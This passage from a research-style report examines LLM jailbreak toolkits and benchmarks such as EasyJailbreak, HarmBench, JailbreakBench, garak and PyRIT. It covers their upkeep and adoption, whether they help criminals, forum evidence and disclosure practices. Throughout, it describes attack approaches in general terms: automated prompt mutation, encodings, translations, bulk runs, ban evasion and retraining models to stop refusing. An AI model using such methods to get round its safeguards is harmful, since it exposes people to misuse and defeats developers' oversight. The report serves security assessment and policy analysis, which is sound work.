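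A team can freeze one version of garak or PyRIT, with one set of options, and use it to compare successive models. This gives the team a private benchmark, with the usual advantages of a benchmark and the same tendency to become outdated. Scoring can still be inconsistent. In *PyRIT Assess*, the consultancy Rubinlake advises against letting PyRIT's results automatically block a software release, because scorers based on language models give false positives and may give different verdicts on the same output.

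Chao and colleagues planned to update JailbreakBench from time to time and to replace its judge if a better one appeared. A new judge would make old and new entries incomparable, but the maintainers could score everything again from the saved responses. If the set of requests grew, or a developer withdrew a commercial model, rescoring wouldn't be enough and someone would have to run the attacks again.

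### Versions and upkeep in late 2026

Researchers still use HarmBench and JailbreakBench in much the same form as in 2024. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists the same four types of HarmBench request as the original paper and describes a classifier trained to approximate human judgment. OpenRT and *Fair ASR* used HarmBench's requests in 2026, and PandaGuard used JailbreakBench's in 2025. This shows that the data remain current as a reference, but not that anyone is still adding to them.

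garak and PyRIT have changed a great deal:

| Project | Version in December 2026 | Ownership and hosting | Change of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 0.18.0 | Began under Leon Derczynski's own GitHub account; now in NVIDIA's | From language models to whole applications, including agents, images and audio |
| PyRIT | 1.2.1 | Still Microsoft's; moved from its Azure GitHub account to its main one | From a Python framework to a framework, a scanner and a graphical interface |

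NVIDIA had taken over hosting garak by December 2024. According to the project home page, NVIDIA's *garak*, the company and outside contributors keep it up to date. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security software, listed version 0.14.0 as the latest release in February 2026, which supports this claim.

PyRIT reached version 1.0.0 on 24 July 2026, and 1.1.0 followed on 4 September. According to Rubinlake, version 1.0.0 renamed several central concepts, dropped support for older code and changed how PyRIT stores conversations. Teams have to convert scripts and saved results from earlier versions, which makes it harder to compare results over several years. Version 1.0.0 also added techniques from garak, so the two tools now overlap more. Microsoft's current project page, *PyRIT*, presents the scanner before the graphical interface and the Python framework.

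Developers are still adapting garak and PyRIT to AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. garak now has a group of probes for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested PyRIT on attacks against agents and looked for gaps in its coverage (*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, 2026). Agents are also starting to run the tests. Operators have to configure garak and PyRIT themselves, whereas the system in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* takes a goal in ordinary language, then assembles the attacks, runs them and writes the report.

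## Who uses the toolkits

EasyJailbreak has a modest following, and its developers seem to have stopped work on it in March 2025. garak and PyRIT have several times as many followers, and NVIDIA and Microsoft have built them into their own products. The test requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are more widely used than any of the software, and most of the Chinese toolkits use one or the other.

### Stars, forks and releases

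The projects keep their code on GitHub, where users can "star" a project to save it to a personal list or "fork" it to make a copy they can change. Star and fork counts for four of the projects come from Ecosyste.ms and date from August and September 2025. The later counts for garak come from Trendshift's popularity-tracking page, *NVIDIA/garak*, and those for PyRIT come from Rubinlake. A dash marks a missing figure.

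| Measure | EasyJailbreak | JailbreakBench | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, August–September 2025 | 699 | 394 | 5,149 | 2,851 |
| Forks, August–September 2025 | 61 | 42 | 554 | 552 |
| Latest star count | 749 (November 2025) | – | about 10,000 (November 2026) | about 4,500 (September 2026) |
| Package downloads in a month | – | 323 (2025) | – | about 80,000 (September 2026) |
| Latest release | 0.1.3 | 1.0.0 | 0.18.0 | 1.2.1 |
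| Latest known code change | March 2025 | around mid-2025 | November 2026 | after 4 September 2026 |
| License | GPL-3.0 | MIT | Apache 2.0 | MIT |

PyRIT had about four times as many GitHub stars as EasyJailbreak in 2025, although both became public in early 2024. garak had more than seven times as many as EasyJailbreak, but it dates from 2023.

EasyJailbreak attracted much of its attention early. The team created the repository on 31 January 2024, and Ecosyste.ms counted 229 stars that spring. That is almost a third of the 749 stars that SourcePulse, another index, listed in November 2025, 26 of them from the previous 30 days. garak gained 769 stars in the 61 days to 16 November 2026, more than EasyJailbreak's total after almost two years.

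Someone who stars a project may never have installed it. Trendshift also lists social media posts that mention garak. Two of them, from October and November 2026, each name ten security tools, including garak and PyRIT, and tell readers to save the list. People who follow that advice star all ten without running any of them.

Forks are slightly more informative, because outside developers usually make one before they propose a change. In 2025, PyRIT had 19 forks for every 100 stars, compared with 11 each for garak and JailbreakBench and 9 for EasyJailbreak. Ecosyste.ms counted 75 code contributors to PyRIT, only four of them with academic email addresses. PyRIT's contributors seem to come mainly from outside universities, though academics may use private addresses.

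garak depended much more on one person. Ecosyste.ms gave it a "development distribution score" of 0.264, which is 1 minus the share of code changes made by the most active contributor. One person had therefore made about 74% of garak's 1,287 recorded changes. The index counted 28 contributors at that point, while Trendshift counted 99 in November 2026. The two services may count differently, so the number of contributors may have grown less than these figures suggest.

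### What downloads leave out

PyRIT has 80,000 monthly downloads from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the usual source of Python software, while JailbreakBench has 323. The counts are a year apart, but growth in that time is unlikely to explain a roughly 250-fold difference.

The number of downloads can be far higher than the number of users. PyPI Stats, the source of PyRIT's figure, excludes downloads by mirrors, which automatically copy every package and new version, from its cumulative totals, but it counts repeated installations by the same user. A company that runs 100 automated tests a day and reinstalls the package for each would add 3,000 downloads a month. Twenty-seven such companies could account for all 80,000. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* warns that download counts are inaccurate and are a poor measure of a package's worth.

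The 323 downloads may also leave out some JailbreakBench users. Chao and colleagues offer its requests through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so researchers can use them without installing the package.

A PyPI count would similarly undercount EasyJailbreak's users, because it would miss many of the researchers who build new attacks. Under the toolkit's instructions, people who only want the ready-made recipes install the package from PyPI, while people who want to add components copy the code from GitHub.

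### The state of EasyJailbreak

The team published at least three versions of the EasyJailbreak package. The first, 0.1.1, appeared on PyPI without a project description, as PyPI's *Easy Jailbreak toolkit* shows. According to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, a service that checks Python packages for security problems, the next version fixed inconsistent names that had made some scripts fail, and 0.1.3 added three contributions from users. Safety CLI listed 0.1.3 as the latest version in 2024, and there is no sign of a newer one.

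The code on GitHub last changed on 27 March 2025. The number of open issues (public bug reports or questions) rose from 4 in spring 2024 to 16 in August 2025. By November, SourcePulse rated the project inactive. Users had opened two issues in the previous 30 days, but nobody had proposed a change to the code.

An unmaintained package can stop working even if its own code doesn't change. EasyJailbreak depends on other Python libraries, and its requirements, as listed by Ecosyste.ms, allow any version of some of them, including pandas and numpy, and any version of OpenAI's library from 1.0.0 onwards. A new installation therefore tends to fetch recent versions that the developers never tested. Chu and colleagues found the same problem in published benchmark code.

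JailbreakBench has not had a new release since 2024 either, but its developers limited which versions of other libraries it accepts. For example, it allows pandas from 2.2.0 to below 3.0.0, and only a narrow range of versions of LiteLLM, the library it uses to reach commercial models. These limits make old experiments easier to repeat, but a user may need a newer LiteLLM to test a newer model, and would then have to change the requirements by hand.

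garak and PyRIT are in much better condition. Trendshift recorded 45 accepted code changes to garak in the 61 days to 16 November 2026. Both NVIDIA and Microsoft have continued to publish new versions.

EasyJailbreak's license may also discourage companies. Under GPL-3.0, anyone who distributes a modified version must release its source code on the same terms. Garak's Apache license and PyRIT's MIT license don't require this. General Analysis, another developer of jailbreak software, offers its toolkit under the GPL but also sells a commercial license, according to SourcePulse's *GA by General-Analysis*. It evidently expects some customers to pay to avoid the GPL's conditions. EasyJailbreak's listings mention no commercial license. A company can still use GPL software internally without publishing anything, so the license would matter mainly to companies building a product.

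### Running, copying and citing

Outsiders have reported problems with EasyJailbreak and contributed fixes, which is the clearest evidence that they have run it. Two new issues in a month suggest that some people were still trying it in late 2025, more than seven months after its last change.

Some researchers who could have built on EasyJailbreak wrote their own code instead. Bugnot and colleagues wrote 12 mutators for their study of combined attacks. Even Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of EasyJailbreak's two creators, built OpenRT separately.

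A project can also take individual attacks from another without adopting the rest. For instance, PyRIT took techniques from garak, including tests for web injection, in which a model's output contains code that a web page may then run. This kind of use would not show up in garak's stars or downloads.

Copying is harder to establish among the Chinese toolkits. Three of EasyJailbreak's successors include 11 of its 12 attacks, but their developers could have taken these from the original papers and code, and several teams could easily have chosen the same attacks independently.

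Papers often cite EasyJailbreak without running it. Shen et al. and Wang et al. list it in tables that compare it with their own toolkits, and *AlcaTRAz* credits it as infrastructure for the field. Four entries in curated lists of AI security tools also point to it, under headings such as "Jailbreaks" and "AI Red Teaming."

A citation count combines all these uses, and shared data can raise it further. Chao and colleagues ask anyone who uses the JailbreakBench requests to consider also citing the AdvBench and HarmBench papers, because some of the requests came from those datasets. One experiment can therefore produce three citations, even if the researcher never opened the other two datasets.

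### Use inside companies

PyRIT has the best-documented use in a company. Microsoft's AI Red Team says that it used PyRIT heavily in its work on more than 100 products, and that the tool helped it find weaknesses faster and cover more kinds of risk. In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced new features for its AI Red Teaming Agent, a service then in public preview that uses PyRIT to test customers' models and agents automatically. According to Rubinlake, the service reports an attack success rate, and customers can run it in data centers in several regions, including France, Sweden and Switzerland. These customers may never install PyRIT themselves, so PyRIT's adoption figures may not include them.

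NVIDIA packages garak as a component of NeMo Evaluator, its software for testing models. Users give it the address of a running model and choose an evaluation.

In both cases the company that deploys the tool also owns it, so these examples are weaker evidence of wider demand. Derczynski and colleagues claim on their project home page that many companies have built successful products on garak.

The outside assessments of PyRIT are more cautious. The Cloud Security Alliance's test shows that an industry body is interested in the tool, but not that its members routinely use it. Rubinlake recommends a short trial on one application, comparing PyRIT's findings with those from manual testing and garak. It would consider the trial a success if PyRIT found new, reproducible weaknesses at a known cost, without too many false positives.

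EasyJailbreak has no comparable record of use in companies. It has also not turned up in any government evaluation or system card, a developer's report on a new model and its safety tests. Companies do not always name their testing software, so some may use it privately.

### Shared requests, different judges

Many other researchers use the requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, though neither benchmark has become a complete standard. The table compares the main experiments of seven projects involving Chinese institutions.

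| Project | Source of requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| EasyJailbreak (2024) | AdvBench | GPT-4-turbo |
| AISafetyLab (2025) | HarmBench, 50 requests | Llama Guard 3 |
| PandaGuard (2025) | JailbreakBench, 100 requests | One set of rules and three language models |
| TeleAI-Safety (2025) | Several existing benchmarks, 342 requests | 19 judges |
| OpenRT (2026) | HarmBench, 200 requests | GPT-4o mini |
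| Jailbreak Foundry (2026) | AdvBench | GPT-4o |
| *Fair ASR* (2026) | HarmBench, 200 requests | Llama Guard 4 |

All seven took their requests from existing datasets, mostly American or European ones, but no two used the same judging setup. The three that used only HarmBench's requests each used a different judge, and none used the classifier that Mazeika and colleagues had trained for HarmBench. PandaGuard used JailbreakBench's requests but not its standard judge.

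A list of requests is easier to reuse than HarmBench's classifier because it is a small file that works with any software and needs no maintenance. The classifier is a large model that users have to run themselves, and it made frequent mistakes in the test by Huang and colleagues. A team that replaces it may get more accurate verdicts, but can no longer compare its attack success rates (ASRs) directly with HarmBench's.

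Even the requests overlap only partly. OpenRT and *Fair ASR* used only HarmBench's standard requests, while AISafetyLab used a smaller selection. ASRs can differ widely between subsets.

AdvBench is still used even though it contains repeated requests, probably because it is old. Many older attacks have published results only on AdvBench, so researchers have to use it to reproduce those results. Each new paper that uses it adds results that later researchers will want to match.

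General Analysis's toolkit, built for security testing, lets users run attacks such as TAP and GCG on their own prompts or on a standard dataset such as HarmBench.

JailbreakBench came closest to offering a complete standard, but outside researchers don't seem to have used its leaderboard much. They have to open a GitHub issue to submit an attack, and by August 2025 the project appears to have had only about a dozen issues of any kind. Researchers may have submitted some attacks another way, but they seem to have used the benchmark's test requests more than its leaderboard.

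### Testing under Chinese rules

China's interim measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion. Under technical guidance from February 2024, providers should test their models with large banks of questions, including some that the model should refuse. The guidance groups these tests by type of harmful content, not by method of attack, so they differ from the toolkits' jailbreak tests. No source connects EasyJailbreak or its successors to this official testing, although TeleAI-Safety's risk categories draw partly on Chinese rules.

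## Whether the toolkits made attacks easier

The toolkits have probably made jailbreaking easier for people who can program, because they save them the work of rebuilding published attacks and running them in bulk. There is much less evidence that the toolkits have helped novices or criminals. Nobody seems to have documented anyone using EasyJailbreak, HarmBench, JailbreakBench or PyRIT to commit a crime, although such use would be hard to detect.

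### Four separate costs

An attacker faces at least four difficulties: finding a method, getting it to work, running it at scale, and obtaining an answer that is useful for causing harm. Toolkits reduce some of these difficulties much more than others.

Attack methods were already easy to find for anyone who followed the research, since EasyJailbreak's attacks came from published papers. Having them in one place helps newcomers more. Toolkits can also preserve material that would otherwise disappear. According to Microsoft, PyRIT includes jailbreak templates from jailbreakchat.com, a website that has since gone offline. Old templates may no longer work, though. AIM, the site's most popular template, failed completely on OpenAI's models in tests by Chao and colleagues.

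Toolkits help most with getting an attack method to work. Released code raised the success rates of rebuilt attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, and EasyJailbreak also spares its users the rebuilding. Zhou and colleagues advertise attacks in "just a few lines of code", and their example program has six statements. Users still need to know some Python, and the example also requires a computer that can run a 13-billion-parameter model and a paid GPT-4 account. Toolkits save the most work for programmers who know little about jailbreak research, and save little when an attack's creators had already released working code.

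Toolkits also make it much easier to run attacks at scale. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the team used PyRIT to produce, send and score more than a thousand prompts. The testers imagined a "low-skilled" attacker, who asked for harmful content in plain English, and an "intermediate" one, who also used encodings, translations into less common languages, and public jailbreaks. PyRIT can apply all three of these techniques automatically, so a low-skilled person who managed to install it could do much of what the testers expected of the intermediate attacker.

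A researcher needs hundreds of answers to calculate a success rate, while an attacker may need only one, but automation still helps the attacker try one method after another. In OpenRT's tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, the ten older text attacks had an average success rate of 5.6%. Five of them never worked, so the other five averaged about 11%. Someone who tried them all would have done better than the overall average suggests, succeeding on at least 11% of requests even if the attacks overlapped as much as possible. If no two attacks had worked on the same request, their rates would add up to about 56%.

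Sending so many harmful requests to a commercial model may alert the provider, a risk that a toolkit does not reduce and may increase. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigations to find and ban 832 accounts that broke its rules on cyber misuse. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found a lively trade in resold chatbot accounts and requests for help evading bans.

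Toolkits help least with getting an answer that is useful for causing harm. Their judges mostly check whether the model complied, not whether its answer would work. A successful jailbreak may also give the attacker nothing new. Mazeika and colleagues could answer half of a sample of AdvBench requests through Google. Even a good answer may contain errors that only an expert would spot. One forum member told others that without basic programming knowledge, they wouldn't know which part of the code a chatbot had written was broken, or how to ask for a fix.

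### Reasons the effect may be small

Chao and colleagues defended the release of JailbreakBench partly by arguing that the code for most jailbreak attacks was already public, so malicious users could already produce such prompts. They added that most of the information requested in the benchmark could be found with a search engine. The first point is weaker for a toolkit, because code spread over a dozen repositories, some of it broken, is harder to use than one package with a common interface.

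The earlier toolkits have also become less effective with age. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt DeepInception and TAP, two of EasyJailbreak's 12 attacks, and neither ever succeeded against GPT-5.1. EasyJailbreak's developers have added nothing since March 2025, so users who want newer attacks have to write them or find them elsewhere.

People who can run an open-weight model can instead remove its safeguards altogether by retraining it to stop refusing, or they can download an "uncensored" version that someone else has retrained. The security company ReliaQuest found forum threads that rank such models. On one Russian-language forum, a member who asked about jailbreak prompts got advice about uncensored models instead.

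According to Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, many criminals lack the computing resources to run uncensored models, and many sellers of criminal chatbots are frauds, so people try to jailbreak mainstream models instead. ReliaQuest found that many forum users will accept a weaker model if it is reliable and unrestricted. Both accounts can be true of different people, and the people Talos describes would still have a use for jailbreaks.

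The main reply to the argument from age is that many widely used models remain vulnerable. The *Jailbreak Foundry* attacks, most of them from 2024 and 2025, succeeded more than 70% of the time on GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B. Stronger models have weaknesses too. The American think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many requests. The institute also broke Claude Fable 5's safeguards in single-turn conversations within hours and extended the method to longer agentic tasks within days.

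The institute's staff are expert testers, so their results show that these models had weaknesses, but not that someone with a ready-made toolkit would have found them. A toolkit probably makes the most difference for moderately secure models, which refuse plain requests but can be jailbroken with published attacks. An attacker doesn't need a toolkit for a model with no safeguards, and an old toolkit is unlikely to be enough for the best-protected models.

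### What criminals appear to use

Hughes and colleagues conducted the largest study of the question. They selected 97,895 threads related to AI, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, from a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages. They used software to sort the threads by topic and analyzed about 3,200 closely. One researcher then read more than 20,000 further discussions.

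Until late 2024, sellers on these forums often advertised "Dark AI", which they usually described as a chatbot without safeguards or one retrained for crime. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that buyers had successfully used these products to learn skills or produce working tools. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that anyone could get equal or better results by using a familiar jailbreak on ChatGPT.

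Similar services are still for sale. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* gives typical prices of €60 to €100 a month for chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Researchers found that the newer WormGPT versions were not purpose-built models. Google similarly found that Xanthorox, which its sellers present as an independent model, relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Some customers were no doubt deceived about what they bought, but the prices also suggest that people will pay to avoid jailbreaking a model themselves, even with free toolkits available.

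Jailbreaking mainstream chatbots became harder for forum members after late 2024. Hughes and colleagues report that working methods were increasingly difficult to find and usually lasted a few days or a week, although many users thought DeepSeek's safeguards were lighter. They consider these difficulties compelling evidence that safeguards hinder novices. Forum members turned to sharing well-established jailbreaks for models that run offline. These models are slower and less capable, but their developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so an old jailbreak keeps working. An unmaintained toolkit also stays useful against these models if it still runs.

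Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* reports that people on crime forums mostly use AI through unstructured prompting, asking for malware as if they were typing into a search engine. Sophos' *AI in the underground* (2026) describes forum members trading prompt templates and role-play tips, and reports that offers to hire or work with AI specialists have increased since January 2026. Cato Networks (2026) followed a forum member called Trim, who gave away six jailbreak techniques and within three months was selling an attack platform built on a commercial model that Trim had bought access to for $4.

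In the cases that Sophos and Cato Networks describe, people learned jailbreaks from other forum members. But Bitsight, another security company, reports a shift from copied prompts to jailbreak tools, so packaged software may be growing more common. All three companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and Hughes and colleagues warn that such firms have an incentive to present small experiments as major trends.

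Jailbreaking may also not be the main obstacle for most criminals. Anthropic concluded from its 832 banned accounts that orchestration, roughly the ability to coordinate AI through the stages of an operation, now distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Check Point Research puts more weight on subject expertise combined with methodical use of AI. Jailbreak toolkits provide none of these, because they automate only the attack on the model's safeguards.

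### What the lack of a documented case means

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence against occasional use by skilled people. Someone who sees a toolkit's prompt on a forum or in a chat log can't easily tell which software produced it, and people who use a toolkit privately have no reason to mention it.

Threat reports may not record this kind of detail either. Anthropic classified the activity of accounts it banned using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hacking methods. The catalog is better suited to describing what people tried to do with Claude than how they got past its refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) groups cases from December 2025 to August 2026 by type of harm, such as cyber operations, scams and biological misuse.

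A large forum study could also miss a rarely mentioned tool. If one AI-related thread in 10,000 named EasyJailbreak, about ten of the threads collected by Hughes and colleagues would mention it, but a random sample of 600 would have a 94% chance of missing them all. A random sample of 20,000 would still have a 14% chance of missing them. The study also leaves out state hackers and serious organized criminals, who are less likely to discuss their methods on such forums.

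The absence is stronger evidence against widespread use by novices. According to Hughes and colleagues, most cybercrime relies on ready-made tools, and forum members gain standing by sharing methods that work. If a free package had reliably jailbroken commercial chatbots, members would probably have shared it, and their complaints about the shortage of working jailbreaks would be hard to explain.

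Hughes and colleagues argue that laboratory jailbreaks are a poor guide to what criminals adopt. They compare these jailbreaks to Rowhammer, a highly complex attack on computer memory that researchers have demonstrated but criminals rarely use. An older, simpler method is often cheaper and already fits the criminal's business. By the same reasoning, a high success rate in a toolkit's benchmark is weak evidence that anyone will use the attack for crime.

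### What each project released and withheld

The four projects all published their code, but they took different precautions.

| Project | Position on misuse | Notice to AI companies before release | Material withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyJailbreak | Supports responsible disclosure and ethical use | None named | None named |
| HarmBench | Accepts that the work could inform more sophisticated attacks | None named | Harmful details in requests; copyrighted text |
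| JailbreakBench | Argues that release will do more good than harm | Prompts and results | None named |
| PyRIT | Opposes malicious use; asks users to report flaws | None named | None named |

In EasyJailbreak's ethics statement, Zhou and colleagues call for responsible disclosure, but they published their results and experimental outputs without naming any company they had notified. Most of the attacks were already public, so companies would mainly have learned from advance notice how well each one worked on their models. The researchers also promise "vigilant monitoring and iterative updates" in response to new threats, but the updates stopped about a year later.

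HarmBench withheld harmful subject matter but published attack methods. Mazeika and colleagues edited the requests and their background material to remove details that could have helped someone cause harm, and published only hashes of the copyrighted passages. But in February 2024 they also released jailbreak prompts from their tests, as Chao and colleagues acknowledge in a correction to their own paper.

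JailbreakBench provides the best evidence that publishing prompts can help defenders. After its release, the success rate of its GCG prompts on OpenAI's models fell to about 5% in a test on 5 June 2024. Chao and colleagues think safety patches were the likely cause. The improvement must have come from GPT-3.5, which had started at 47%, because GPT-4 had started at only 4%.

The case for releasing an attack program is weaker than the case for releasing prompts. A company can block a published prompt or train its model to refuse it, and Chao and colleagues hoped that developers would use their collection for such training. But a program can search for new prompts after the company has dealt with the old ones. To stop it, the company has to make the model resist the method. EasyJailbreak and HarmBench released both prompts and programs, so the evidence from JailbreakBench supports only their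 release of prompts.

In its PyRIT paper, Microsoft says the tool helps security researchers test their own systems because it "lowers the barrier to entry" for attacks on AI models. Microsoft also asks users to act legally and to report weaknesses to the developer or platform concerned, but it has no practical way to limit the tool to people who do so, because anyone can download it.

The toolkits' licenses don't limit misuse. The MIT license and the GPL both let people run the software for any purpose, and the GPL's source-sharing conditions would do little to deter a criminal.

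### The comparison with penetration-testing tools

Security specialists had a similar argument long before language models, over tools for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, collects exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and runs them through one interface, much as EasyJailbreak does with jailbreaks. Supporters argue that defenders need to know which flaws an attacker could actually use, and that serious attackers will have the exploits anyway. Critics answer that a ready-made tool lets people carry out attacks they could never have built.

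Criminals adopt tools made for testers. In April 2026, Sophos found a forum member advertising an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing tool. Its advertised features included a connection to Claude. The same month, another member promoted Metatron, a free AI assistant for penetration testers, to encourage others to explore malicious uses of legitimate tools. Sophos did not check whether the advertised products worked as described. Hughes and colleagues trace the habit to the 1990s, when young hackers started out using other people's tools with little idea of how they worked.

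There is also evidence that attack tools help defenders. Over several rounds, Microsoft tested Phi-3 with PyRIT and retrained the model to correct the problems, and its harmful output fell significantly in every category. However, Microsoft was assessing its own tool and model, and the result doesn't separate PyRIT's contribution from the human testers'. The company also cites a review that found responsible disclosure can make software safer, but telling a developer about a flaw is different from giving the public a tool to exploit it.

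The comparison is imperfect because companies repair software and models differently. A software company can usually fix a particular flaw completely, but its customers stay exposed until they install the update. An AI company can update a hosted model for all its users at once, but blocking one jailbreak leaves many others that exploit the same general weakness. The company can't apply even this partial fix to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

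Reporting practices are also less settled for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Software companies have long-established ways to rate how serious a flaw is, which helps them decide what to fix first. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026, it was still working with partners on an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks.

A software exploit can give an attacker direct control of a machine, whereas a jailbroken chatbot usually provides only text, which the attacker must then know how to use. The difference is smaller for AI agents, which can run programs and carry out tasks. A person who jailbreaks an agent may need much less expertise to cause harm with it, so a toolkit that makes jailbreaking even slightly easier could matter more for agents than for chatbots.
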